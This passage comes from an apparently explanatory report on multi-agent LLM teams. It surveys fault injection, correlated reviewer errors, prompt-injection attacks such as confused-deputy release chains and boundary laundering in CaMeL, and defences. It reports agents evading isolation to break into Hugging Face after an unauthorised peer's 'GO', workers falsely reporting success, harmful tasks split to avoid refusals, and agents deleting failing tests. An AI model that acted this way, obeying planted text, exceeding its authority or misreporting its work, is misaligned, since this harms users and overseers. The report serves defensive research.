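A stronger model helped against false statements. MetaGPT still solved 45% of the tasks it had solved without them when it used GPT-5, and 23% when it used DeepSeek-V3. The stronger model did worse when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept answers without checking them, then put errors into the answers. Table-Critic kept 71% of its solved tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the instruction and DeepSeek-V3 often didn't. This is a better argument for enforcing checks in code than for using weaker models, since a model that ignores bad instructions will probably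 ignore some good ones too. A sentence in a prompt can't switch off checks in code, whether it comes from a careless developer or from hostile text. MetaGPT's filters for duplicated and looping messages are ordinary code, and it kept over 93% of its solved tasks under those faults.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty, either by rewriting its role prompt so that it would introduce subtle errors or by altering its messages directly. They tested six systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams such as MetaGPT, by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk back and forth, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2%), so the ranking is more reliable than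 the figures. Programming had the largest loss of the four tasks, at 22.6%.

Faults higher in the agent hierarchy did more damage. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the coding problems with a faulty Engineer and 22.0% with a faulty Product Manager.

In this study, a faulty coder cut one linear team's score from 76.2% to 43.3%. Adding an agent that inspected and corrected every message brought the score back to 74.4%. When the other agents also had instructions to challenge each other's work, the score reached 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss.

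But these errors were artificial. A model that adds a bug on request can often recognise the bug too, so v in the formula above is probably close to 1. When a model makes a mistake while trying to be correct, another copy of it may well miss it. Fault injection is therefore more useful for tracing where errors spread than for estimating how many natural errors a reviewer would catch.

### Why two studies rank topologies differently

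Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, report nearly the opposite ranking from more than 29,000 runs. They built three workflows in AutoGen and ran them with three models on 100 tasks, including repairs to real code repositories. They dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones. The flat team succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy.

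The two studies injected different kinds of fault, and they also use the same names for different teams.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | An agent writes something wrong | A sound message arrives damaged, late or not at all |
| "Hierarchical" | A higher agent sees several answers to the same subtask | One supervisor has one worker |
| "Flat" | Agents talk back and forth | A chain has a spare route to the last agent |
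| Most resilient | Hierarchical | Flat |

In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, the agent at the top can compare a wrong answer with other answers. The supervisor in the newer study receives only one message from one worker, so it has nothing to compare. In the flat team, the worker's evidence reaches the agent that makes the final decision both directly and through a verifier. If one copy is lost, the other still arrives. But if the worker is wrong, both copies contain the same mistake, so the second route should do little against a faulty agent.

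The 53% also depends on which faults the researchers chose. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's report to the verifier or supervisor, which is the message the spare route bypasses. When a fault affected an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the three topologies differed by less than one percentage point.

The basic workflows also had no way to resend that report. In a follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues added resending and a filter for duplicates, and success under lost and duplicated messages rose from 0% to 100%. The 3% therefore comes from a team with one route and no second attempt, and is weak evidence about hierarchies in general. The scoring was also strict, since on some tasks a correct answer counted only if the expected evidence had arrived with it.

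Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a central agent limits error amplification, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the finding comes from ordinary runs and its best-known figures are estimates of extra work. No published study seems to have tested both kinds of fault on the same topologies. The existing results fit the simpler rule that a team recovers if some agent can still get the correct information from an unaffected source.

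Zhou and colleagues saw this directly when they removed a tool result from tasks on a shop's administration site. The needed table appeared again later in 82 of 110 such runs in the chain and the hierarchy, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Coding teams often have a second source for lost information, because a lead that loses a worker's report can still open the worker's files.

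### Errors that look like normal work

A lost message usually causes a visible failure, but an incomplete one may not. Suppose worker A reports, "store.py saves and loads tasks. Dates are day-month-year." If the second sentence is lost, the report still looks complete, so the lead has no reason to ask for more, and worker B writes a filter for the wrong date format.

Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failed runs with complete records showed no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, 26.3% when a message's meaning had changed, and zero when the worker's report never arrived.

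The spare route hardly reduced these silent failures. They occurred in 17.6% of the chain's runs and 16.6% of the flat team's, although the flat team failed far less often overall. In one follow-up experiment, the flat team succeeded in every run under a fault, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence, which a developer who measures only final success would miss.

Agents also ignore evidence they receive. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the run ended, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

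An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the team changed its next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back. The arithmetic assumes that a caught error gets fixed, which was not true in these runs. However, the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch and fix errors in general. Wang and colleagues also didn't have people check the labels, although most of the labelled starting points were close to those that people had marked earlier.

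### The Writer and the Safeguard

AutoGen included an early test of a separate reviewing agent, the Safeguard, in a system that answered questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier stopped shipping to one customer. An agent called the Commander received the question and asked another agent, the Writer, for code to answer it. The Commander then sent the code to the Safeguard and ran it only if the Safeguard raised no objection. Otherwise, it returned the code to the Writer with an explanation.

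The gains in F1 that Wu and colleagues reported for this arrangement, 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo, come from a test set in which half the tasks were unsafe. They are a poor guide to everyday use, where unsafe code is presumably much rarer. F1 combines the dangers a checker catches (TP), its false alarms (FP) and the dangers it misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A hypothetical checker catches 90% of unsafe programs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On 50 safe and 50 unsafe programs, it catches 45, misses 5 and raises 5 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.90. On 1,000 programs of which 10 are unsafe, it catches 9, misses 1 and raises 99 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.15. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second about 11 of every 12 warnings are false, and a person who has to read them may soon stop paying attention.

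### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

A reviewing agent that runs on a different model can still share the first model's blind spots, because different models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

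More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. Choosing a reviewing agent from another company may therefore help less than developers hope.

The errors also distort grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from the same company as the grading model often gained the most.

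Majority voting can also reject correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models answered correctly.

These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't give a value for v, which depends on how often the reviewer misses an error the author has made. A multiple-choice question also has only a few wrong answers, while a program can be wrong in many ways.

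People also share blind spots. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification the same way. Two developers could easily read a request for "a due-date filter" the same way too.

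Evidence on models reviewing their own code suggests that v, the share of errors that review catches, varies widely between models. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) studied the translation of Python 2 programs into Python 3, where a translated program can run without an error message and still behave differently. For example, dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. Across all models, self-review caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour that the models had introduced, which would give a success rate of 92% in the five-stage example. One model approved all of its own errors, which would leave the success rate at 77%. The model that made the most errors caught all of them.

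Some models generated a correct explanation of the difference between the two versions of Python, followed by the conclusion that the behaviour hadn't changed. A well-argued review is therefore weak evidence that the code is right. A developer needs to know the rate for the particular model and kind of error, so the average of 68% is of little use.

A second review by the same model can add new findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the distinct findings in either review. If both reviews list the same number of findings, about 31% of those in the second are new. Some of these may be false alarms, however, and both reviews can still miss the same errors.

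### Reviewing code and running it

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A developer who responds to missed bugs by writing a longer, sterner reviewer prompt may therefore cause more damage to working code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) sensibly measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts repairs and new errors separately. By that measure, a reviewer that fixes eight programs and breaks six has a net gain of two.

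Running tests on a program gives evidence that comments in the code can't change. Huang and colleagues found that adding a comment that the bug "had been corrected" could make all six of their systems accept code that was still wrong. Most of the systems also handled syntax errors better than code that runs but does the wrong thing. Syntax errors barely affected one system that used a compiler.

Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding a second reviewer with the same blind spots, even if the check has a lower catch rate, because it can catch errors that both reviewers would miss. With one reviewer that can't detect half the errors, the success rate is 86%. A second reviewer with the same blind spots and the same 80% catch rate on detectable errors raises this only to 88%, even if its misses are otherwise independent. If the team instead adds tests that catch 60% of the errors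 the first reviewer missed, whether or not that reviewer could have detected them, the error rate per stage falls to 1.2% and the success rate rises to 94%.

The limited measurements for coding are consistent with this. Executable feedback accounted for nearly all of MetaGPT's lead on short problems, and Ashrafi found that testing agents that only read the code added complexity without improving accuracy.

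Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. By their estimate, an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, and tests in only 21%. But most of their runs were attempts to answer research questions, which often involve no program to test. A model also made the estimate in hindsight, after reading the whole run, and nobody reran the agents with a judge in place. The estimate still suggests that a reviewing agent in a coding team could usefully compare the user's request, the workers' reports and the test results, and look for contradictions that others have missed.

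Tests can miss errors too. In the MetaGPT version of the to-do list, the test passed although the program left out overdue tasks. A second model that read the same requirements document would probably also have approved the program. The user could prevent this by writing one example before the work starts: "If rent was due yesterday and I haven't paid it, it should be on today's list." Any agent can turn that sentence into a test, and the expected result doesn't depend on how a model interprets "due-date filter".

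## Hostile instructions and borrowed permissions

The errors described so far were accidents, or faults that researchers planted to imitate accidents. Attackers can also plant text deliberately, using prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a model receives the user's request and the material it should work on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data.

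Coding agents that work alone are still vulnerable. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted content in code repositories and gave agents ordinary jobs in them. The agents acted on the content in 44.7% of runs when asked to run the project's tests, and in 29.6% when asked to set up the environment. They read the planted content less often in the test runs, so exposure doesn't explain the gap. They seem to have treated set-up files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. They raised an alert in 30.9% of the set-up runs but only 8.2% of the test runs.

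### Two reasonable permissions

A team adds a second way in. Suppose the to-do program is now public and two agents maintain it.

| Agent | Reads | Can do | Why this looks safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage agent | Bug reports that anyone can post | Write summaries for the release agent | It can't change or publish anything |
| Release agent | Summaries and the project's code | Publish new versions | It never reads text from strangers |

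A stranger posts a bug report that describes a real fault in the date filter and asks for the next release to include the stranger's own code. The triage agent accurately reports that the date filter is broken, that a fix has been supplied and that a release has been requested. Its message doesn't show that the request came from a stranger, and the release agent publishes the code.

Each permission is sensible alone, but together they let anyone who can post a bug report influence what users install. More generally, if text from a source can reach an agent through any chain of messages or files, that source may be able to use every permission the agent has. In practice the source may get less access, since agents can refuse requests or leave them out of a summary. But if any agent in a team can message any other, a single agent that reads public text could give a stranger access to every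 permission in the team.

Security researchers call the release agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a computing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy wrote that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources" and concluded that it couldn't keep them apart. He proposed that users hand over permission for a file along with its name, so that the compiler would never use its own authority on a user's behalf. Under that rule, a request that began with a stranger would carry only the stranger's permissions,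 and the release would fail.

In February 2026, something similar to the to-do example happened to Cline, a coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly obtained publishing credentials by using prompt injection against the agent that sorted Cline's public bug reports, together with a weakness in its build system. The actor then released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another program, OpenClaw. Cline withdrew the release the same day and found no evidence that user data had leaked. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact low. The case illustrates combined permissions better than misplaced trust between agents, because the attack went through the build system rather than a message to a second agent.

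### What attacks on teams have achieved

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports tests of the AutoGen, MetaGPT and CrewAI frameworks. Averaged across models, hostile web content led teams of agents to run malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the set-up. That range is approximate, because the rates for individual models in the same table average 49% to 77%. Ordinary prompt injections almost never worked. The successful attacks imitated the routine status reports that agents rely on to coordinate. GPT-4o never ran the code when a user directly asked it to, but teams using GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web trials.

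GPT-4o and the other models in that study are long out of date, and two tests of newer models had different results. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tools for a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks among specialised agents under an orchestrator. A team using GPT-5.5 with no special defence resisted all 949 attacks. However, those attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and the paper cites a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model.

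Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, gave the attacker more power by letting it control everything one worker reported. They wrote 14 tasks that each run into an unexpected obstacle. Against Magentic-One running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker reached its goal in 65% of trials. Some goals were mild, such as getting the orchestrator to give a subtask to a different agent, while others involved encrypting the user's files.

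Planted content can also outlast the run in which it arrives, because agents copy it into files and memories that later agents read. Studies disagree about how far it spreads. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), it reached a first agent in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5% (three of 60 runs). In *CARI* (2026), it passed through all five hops with each of three models, although each agent started afresh and shared only a file with the one before. *CARI* required the next agent to run that file and used a fairly mild planted goal (collecting the machine's network address), and either could explain the difference.

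How far a belief spreads between agents also depends on its content. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a shared project and gave one of them a belief to spread by message. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could message only one other, the belief rarely spread beyond that second agent, so limiting who can message whom seems to slow the spread.

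### Filters and least privilege

The easiest defence to add is a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost immune to them. However, the warning described the same threat that the experiment then tested, and agents may not recognise a bug report containing an unwelcome request as a self-spreading idea.

A message filter checks each message before the recipient gets it. Mallick and colleagues added one to Kaer, their own orchestrator system, in which a model compares each worker's output with its instructions. When the attacker hid instructions in apparently finished work, the filter raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and the related GPT-5.6 Terra. The number of harmless tasks completed hardly changed with these two models, but with DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose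 from 29 to 38 of 70, because the filter also caught ordinary mistakes. The filter requires an extra model call for each piece of work a worker reports as finished.

A filter can't guarantee safety, because the filtering model has to read the hostile text and may follow it. The filter also checks only one message at a time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that attacks combining several weaknesses succeed because each step looks legitimate alone. The triage agent's accurate summary is an example of such a step.

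Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs. In Kaer, a gateway between the agents and their tools forwards a call only if it comes from the agent whose turn it is and uses a tool granted for that subtask. This would stop the triage agent from publishing anything, but not the release agent, which needs permission to publish. The gateway also doesn't inspect what an agent passes to a permitted tool. For the to-do project, it would be better to let only the user request releases or to have a person approve each one.

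Mallick and colleagues didn't measure how much the gateway alone reduces task completion. They did test an earlier defence, ControlValve, which restricts which agents can call which others by fixing the permitted sequences before work begins. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these restrictions alone reduced completed tasks from 91.4% to 75.7% and raised the share of blocked attacks only from 35.0% to 42.2%.

### Keeping track of where text came from

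Another defence, close to Hardy's remedy, is to label each piece of text with its origin and keep the label attached as agents summarise the text and pass it on. The triage agent's summary would still carry the label "public bug report", and a rule could forbid releases that depend on text with that label.

The label showing where a claim came from has to stay with it through every hand-off. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that gives little weight to untrusted sources. A false claim from the web had no effect on the system, but the same claim always succeeded when it arrived through a trusted tool. When the system tracked the claim's origin through that tool, the success rate fell back to zero.

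The drawback is that untrusted sources are often right. When a true correction came from a low-trust source, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. Bug reports are corrections of this kind, so a maintainer who ignores strangers will not hear about the missing overdue tasks. Finer labels may help. *MemLineage* (2026) found that labelling an agent's whole context as untrusted blocked useful work, while labelling each value passed to a tool preserved that work and still blocked the attacker's values. Labelling each value caused no false alarms on harmless workflows, but those workflows were scripted, so the results will probably be worse on real projects. In the to-do project, the release agent could accept a fault description from a public report but accept code only from the project's own agents.

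### CaMeL: a plan fixed before reading

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, fixes the steps before any untrusted text arrives. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, an agent works in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole job.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
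3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second, quarantined model does it. This model has no access to privileged tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origin of the inputs against any rules the developer has set.

Hostile text can then change what a variable contains, but it can't add a step to the program. If the user asks for a summary of the bug reports, the program has no release step, so nothing written in a report can trigger a release.

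This guarantee applies to a single agent, and it can fail when that agent calls another as a tool. Suppose the lead agent and the release agent both use CaMeL, and the lead's program is:

```
reports = read_bug_reports()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these reports", reports)
release_agent("Fix the bug described here: " + summary)
```

The lead follows its program exactly, but the release agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore reads the summary and uses it to plan a new program. If the summary includes the stranger's request for a release, that request can become a step in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2. Text planted in a database led the last agent to send job applicants' details to an outsider.

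They also prove that the problem is general, under the mild assumption that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another. If the agent that reads untrusted text has an agent below it, some request will make it pass that text down as an instruction. If it has only an agent above it, some request will make the higher agent send the text back down in a second call. The proof does not show how common such requests are. In the tests, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, all of them through boundary laundering.

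Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call into an instruction and a set of variables:

```
release_agent("Fix the bug described in 'report'",
              variables = {"report": summary})
```

The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the variables' contents. Each cell in the table lists the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

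| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1%, 1.5% | 53.6%, 0% | 52.6%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6%, 0% | 73.2%, 0% | 66.0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4%, 36.1% | 38.1%, 0.5% | 24.7%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3%, 24.6% | 42.3%, 0.4% | 26.8%, 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest. That description is fair for Fable 5, whose scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, but GPT-4.1 lost about a third of the tasks it could still do with ordinary CaMeL. GPT-5.5's score fell by 21 percentage points with no measured security gain, since none of the attacks had worked on it without multi-CaMeL. The case for using multi-CaMeL with such a model depends on the threat from attackers who adapt, which the benchmark didn't test.

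Most of the lost tasks needed a step that an agent could identify only after reading something. Fixing bugs is largely this kind of work, because nobody can plan the repair before reading the report and the code. The tests didn't cover programming, where the share of lost tasks may well be higher.

Multi-CaMeL also has limits. Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, so if the plan includes "publish at once if the fault is severe", a stranger can trigger immediate publication by claiming that the fault is severe. The interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies. The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one agent above it, so it doesn't apply to teams in which all the agents message each other.

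### When the plan has to change

When a worker fails, many orchestrators read its explanation and write a new plan, which can undo an earlier restriction. Suppose the original plan doesn't include a release, but the triage agent, influenced by a hostile bug report, returns a message that it can't continue until somebody publishes an update. If the orchestrator adds that step, whoever wrote the bug report has in effect added a release to the plan.

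ControlValve's permitted sequences don't solve this well. If they allow for every possible failure, they restrict very little. If the system writes new ones after each failure, it has to base them on the same untrusted reports. Kaer instead limits what a failed worker can tell the planner:

1. The worker picks its reasons from a fixed list, such as "input artifact absent" or "capability not granted". Mallick and colleagues based the list on the failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues.
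2. The planner receives only those reasons, with none of the worker's own text.
3. It repairs the plan with seven set operations, such as running a subtask again, giving it to another agent or adding a new one. It can't change completed work.
4. The orchestrator checks that the new plan uses only permitted tools and sends outputs only to permitted agents. Any additional permission needs the user's consent.
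5. After a fixed number of failures, the task ends.

The triage agent could therefore report that it lacked a capability, but it couldn't ask for a release in its own words. The next table gives the share of harmless tasks completed, then the share of attacks blocked, both without the message filter.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magentic-One, no defence | 91.4%, 35.0% | 78.6%, 47.8% | 84.3%, 50.1% |
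| ControlValve, all rules | 54.3%, 69.8% | 34.3%, 80.4% | 54.3%, 78.7% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3%, 75.7% | 60.0%, 76.3% | 51.4%, 72.3% |
| Kaer | 64.3%, 92.3% | 65.7%, 88.0% | 41.4%, 79.9% |

With the GPT models, Kaer blocked more attacks than ControlValve and completed more tasks. With DeepSeek, it was barely safer than ControlValve and completed fewer tasks than any other system. Across the three models, Kaer's task completion rate was 27, 13 and 43 percentage points lower than Magentic-One's. The percentages for harmless tasks come from only 14 tasks, each run five times, and Kaer solved the same eight with both GPT models. A different set of tasks could therefore change these percentages considerably.

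The tasks Kaer failed usually depended on a detail that the fixed list can't express, such as where a missing file is. Free-text reports give the planner such details. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they raised completion by ten points, but successful attacks rose from 63 to 199.

Shielding the planner from workers' text also hides evidence it needs. With the GPT models, the most successful attack against Kaer was for the worker to do nothing and report success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this worked in 34% of trials, but it never worked against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Kaer's message filter, which reads the outputs the planner can't see, stopped nearly all of these attacks.

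## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team

Kaer's defences assume that an attacker controls a worker. Suppose instead that nobody is attacking, and that every agent on the to-do team passed its developer's safety tests while working alone. If that guaranteed the team was safe too, developers could test one model and let users build any team from it.

Well-behaved agents would always make a well-behaved team if safety were compositional. A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Being made of steel is compositional, but weighing less than a kilogram isn't, because parts that each weigh less than a kilogram can together weigh more.

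### Refusal, honesty and staying within the task

An agent can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the harm. A worker that reads only its own brief has less information to judge by than an agent that reads the whole request, so a team may carry out a request that its agents would each refuse if they read all of it.

Honesty partly carries over from the agents to the team. Suppose worker B reports that its filter passes its tests, and the tester reports that the program ran without errors. Relying on both, the lead tells the user that the filter works, but the filter still hides overdue tasks. No agent has lied, so the team is honest in that narrow sense, but the user has received a false report.

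When work is delegated, a worker can keep to its brief and still go beyond what the user allowed. For example, if the user asks for tasks.txt to be left alone but the worker's brief says only "convert the existing data to the new format", the worker can rewrite that file without departing from its brief.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use a small example to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Agent α₁ sends the number 1 to its partner and stops. Agent β₁ runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and otherwise stops. Agents α₂ and β₂ do the same with the number 2. Each agent is safe alone, because the α agents run nothing and the β agents never get a message. Pairing α₁ with β₂ is also safe, but when α₁ is paired with β₁, β₁ runs the dangerous program.

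Therefore, no list of approved agents can sort all pairs correctly. The list would have to include α₁ and β₂, which are safe together, and α₂ and β₁, which are also safe together, but then it would approve the unsafe pair α₁ and β₁. A cautious developer could leave every β agent off the list, though this would reject some safe teams.

The β agents look safe only because nobody has sent them messages, and a tester who tried every number would catch them. A second proof avoids this weakness by splitting a dangerous program q between two agents. One turns the input x into 2x + a, where a is an odd number, and the other reverses this step and then computes what q would have computed. Neither program is equivalent to q, so even a perfect detector for q, attached to each agent separately, lets both run. The second program performs nearly all of q's computation, so a real monitor might well flag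 it. But the proof does identify a problem that is new with teams, which is that each monitor has access to only part of the computation. A monitor that read both agents' contexts would face the single-agent problem, which Franco and Gershenson show is already hard.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for capabilities. Two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even when each lacks some of the capabilities it requires. The triage and release agents did the same with their permissions.

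These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often real teams go wrong. Experiments can show this, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it discusses established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A team's bad behavior may just expose a fault that each agent already had.

### Harmful work in harmless parts

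Suppose a user asks the lead for a version of the to-do program that secretly copies everyone's tasks to the user's server. The lead asks one worker for a function that exports tasks to a file, another for a function that uploads a file to an address in the settings, and a third for code that runs both whenever the program starts. The workers haven't seen the word "secretly" in the user's request, and an ordinary backup feature needs the same three parts.

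*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent always refused when it worked alone, but almost never refused when it worked in a team whose orchestrator had split up the task. In one example, a model given the objective as a series of subtasks followed them until it had downloaded and run a malicious script. Agents usually refused when they first read a task or not at all. A worker in a team is therefore most likely to refuse when it first reads a subtask, which is when it has the least information.

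*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest comparison. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team using the same model. Ten were business proposals based on real cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. The other two were programming tasks with a built-in temptation. One was to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false stories drew more views. The other was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

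The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1. For the programming tasks, the ethics score depends on how many false stories the program recommends or how many sepsis cases it misses.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
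| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business goal better than single agents but behaved worse on all three. Part of the gap in the proposals arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When the researchers excluded refusals, 78% of the gap remained. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also scored the teams' work lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

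The transcripts suggest that ethical concerns got lost when the manager divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised them, while agents assigned a financial projection or a web search did not. In the news task, the single agent combined a model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team used a model alone in 37 of 50. The to-do team lost the rule about overdue tasks in the same way, although that rule had been written down and the ethical concerns had not.

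The sepsis result has another possible explanation. Teams tried a wider range of methods than single agents, and that alone may have led them to cheaper and more dangerous programs. The effect also depends on the model, since two of the three gaps nearly disappeared with the newer Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed little or no gap, but this is weak reassurance because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

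### Majorities and confident peers

Agents can also talk each other out of correct judgments. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch had people answer easy questions after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with it about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts this test for models by listing seven identical wrong answers from earlier participants in the prompt.

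Conformity removes much of the reason for asking several agents. Suppose seven agents each have a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is right 71% of the time. If six of them copy the first to speak, the group is right 60% of the time, no better than one agent.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one study that found conformity in all eleven models it tested, though larger models were more independent, and another that found models conformed more when their peers were numerous and sounded confident. Instructing agents to stand their ground could have a drawback, because in a study of 23 models, measures that helped a model resist wrong peers generally made it less willing to accept correct ones. Having the models reason first made them better at both on questions they could work out, but not on hard science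 questions or factual recall. This is encouraging for programming, where an agent can often settle a disagreement by running the code.

A correct majority can also switch to a wrong answer. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents judged a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four began with the right answer, none of them more than 63% confident. After three rounds of exchanging reasons, the group settled on the wrong answer, and one agent that had started out right was 80% confident in it. The order in which agents speak can also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that rearranging the same roles caused large changes in outcomes, even though every agent's prompt contained the same standards.

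The most serious case so far happened during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped short of running code on Hugging Face's servers because this would be unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to approve it, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived.

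*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same incident. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. They joined partly because they expected the results to be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. This is strong evidence that agents can draw each other into misconduct. It doesn't show that well-behaved agents began to misbehave, because the main model had already cheated more and more during training and the tests ran with reduced safeguards.

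### Weak tests that suit both sides

A coding agent and a test-writing agent can both finish sooner if the tests are weak. Suppose the tester writes ten tests for the to-do list and the code passes nine. The tenth adds a task with no date, and the filter crashes. The coder replies that the request never mentioned such tasks, which is true, so the tester deletes the test. The team's score is

r = tests passed / tests written

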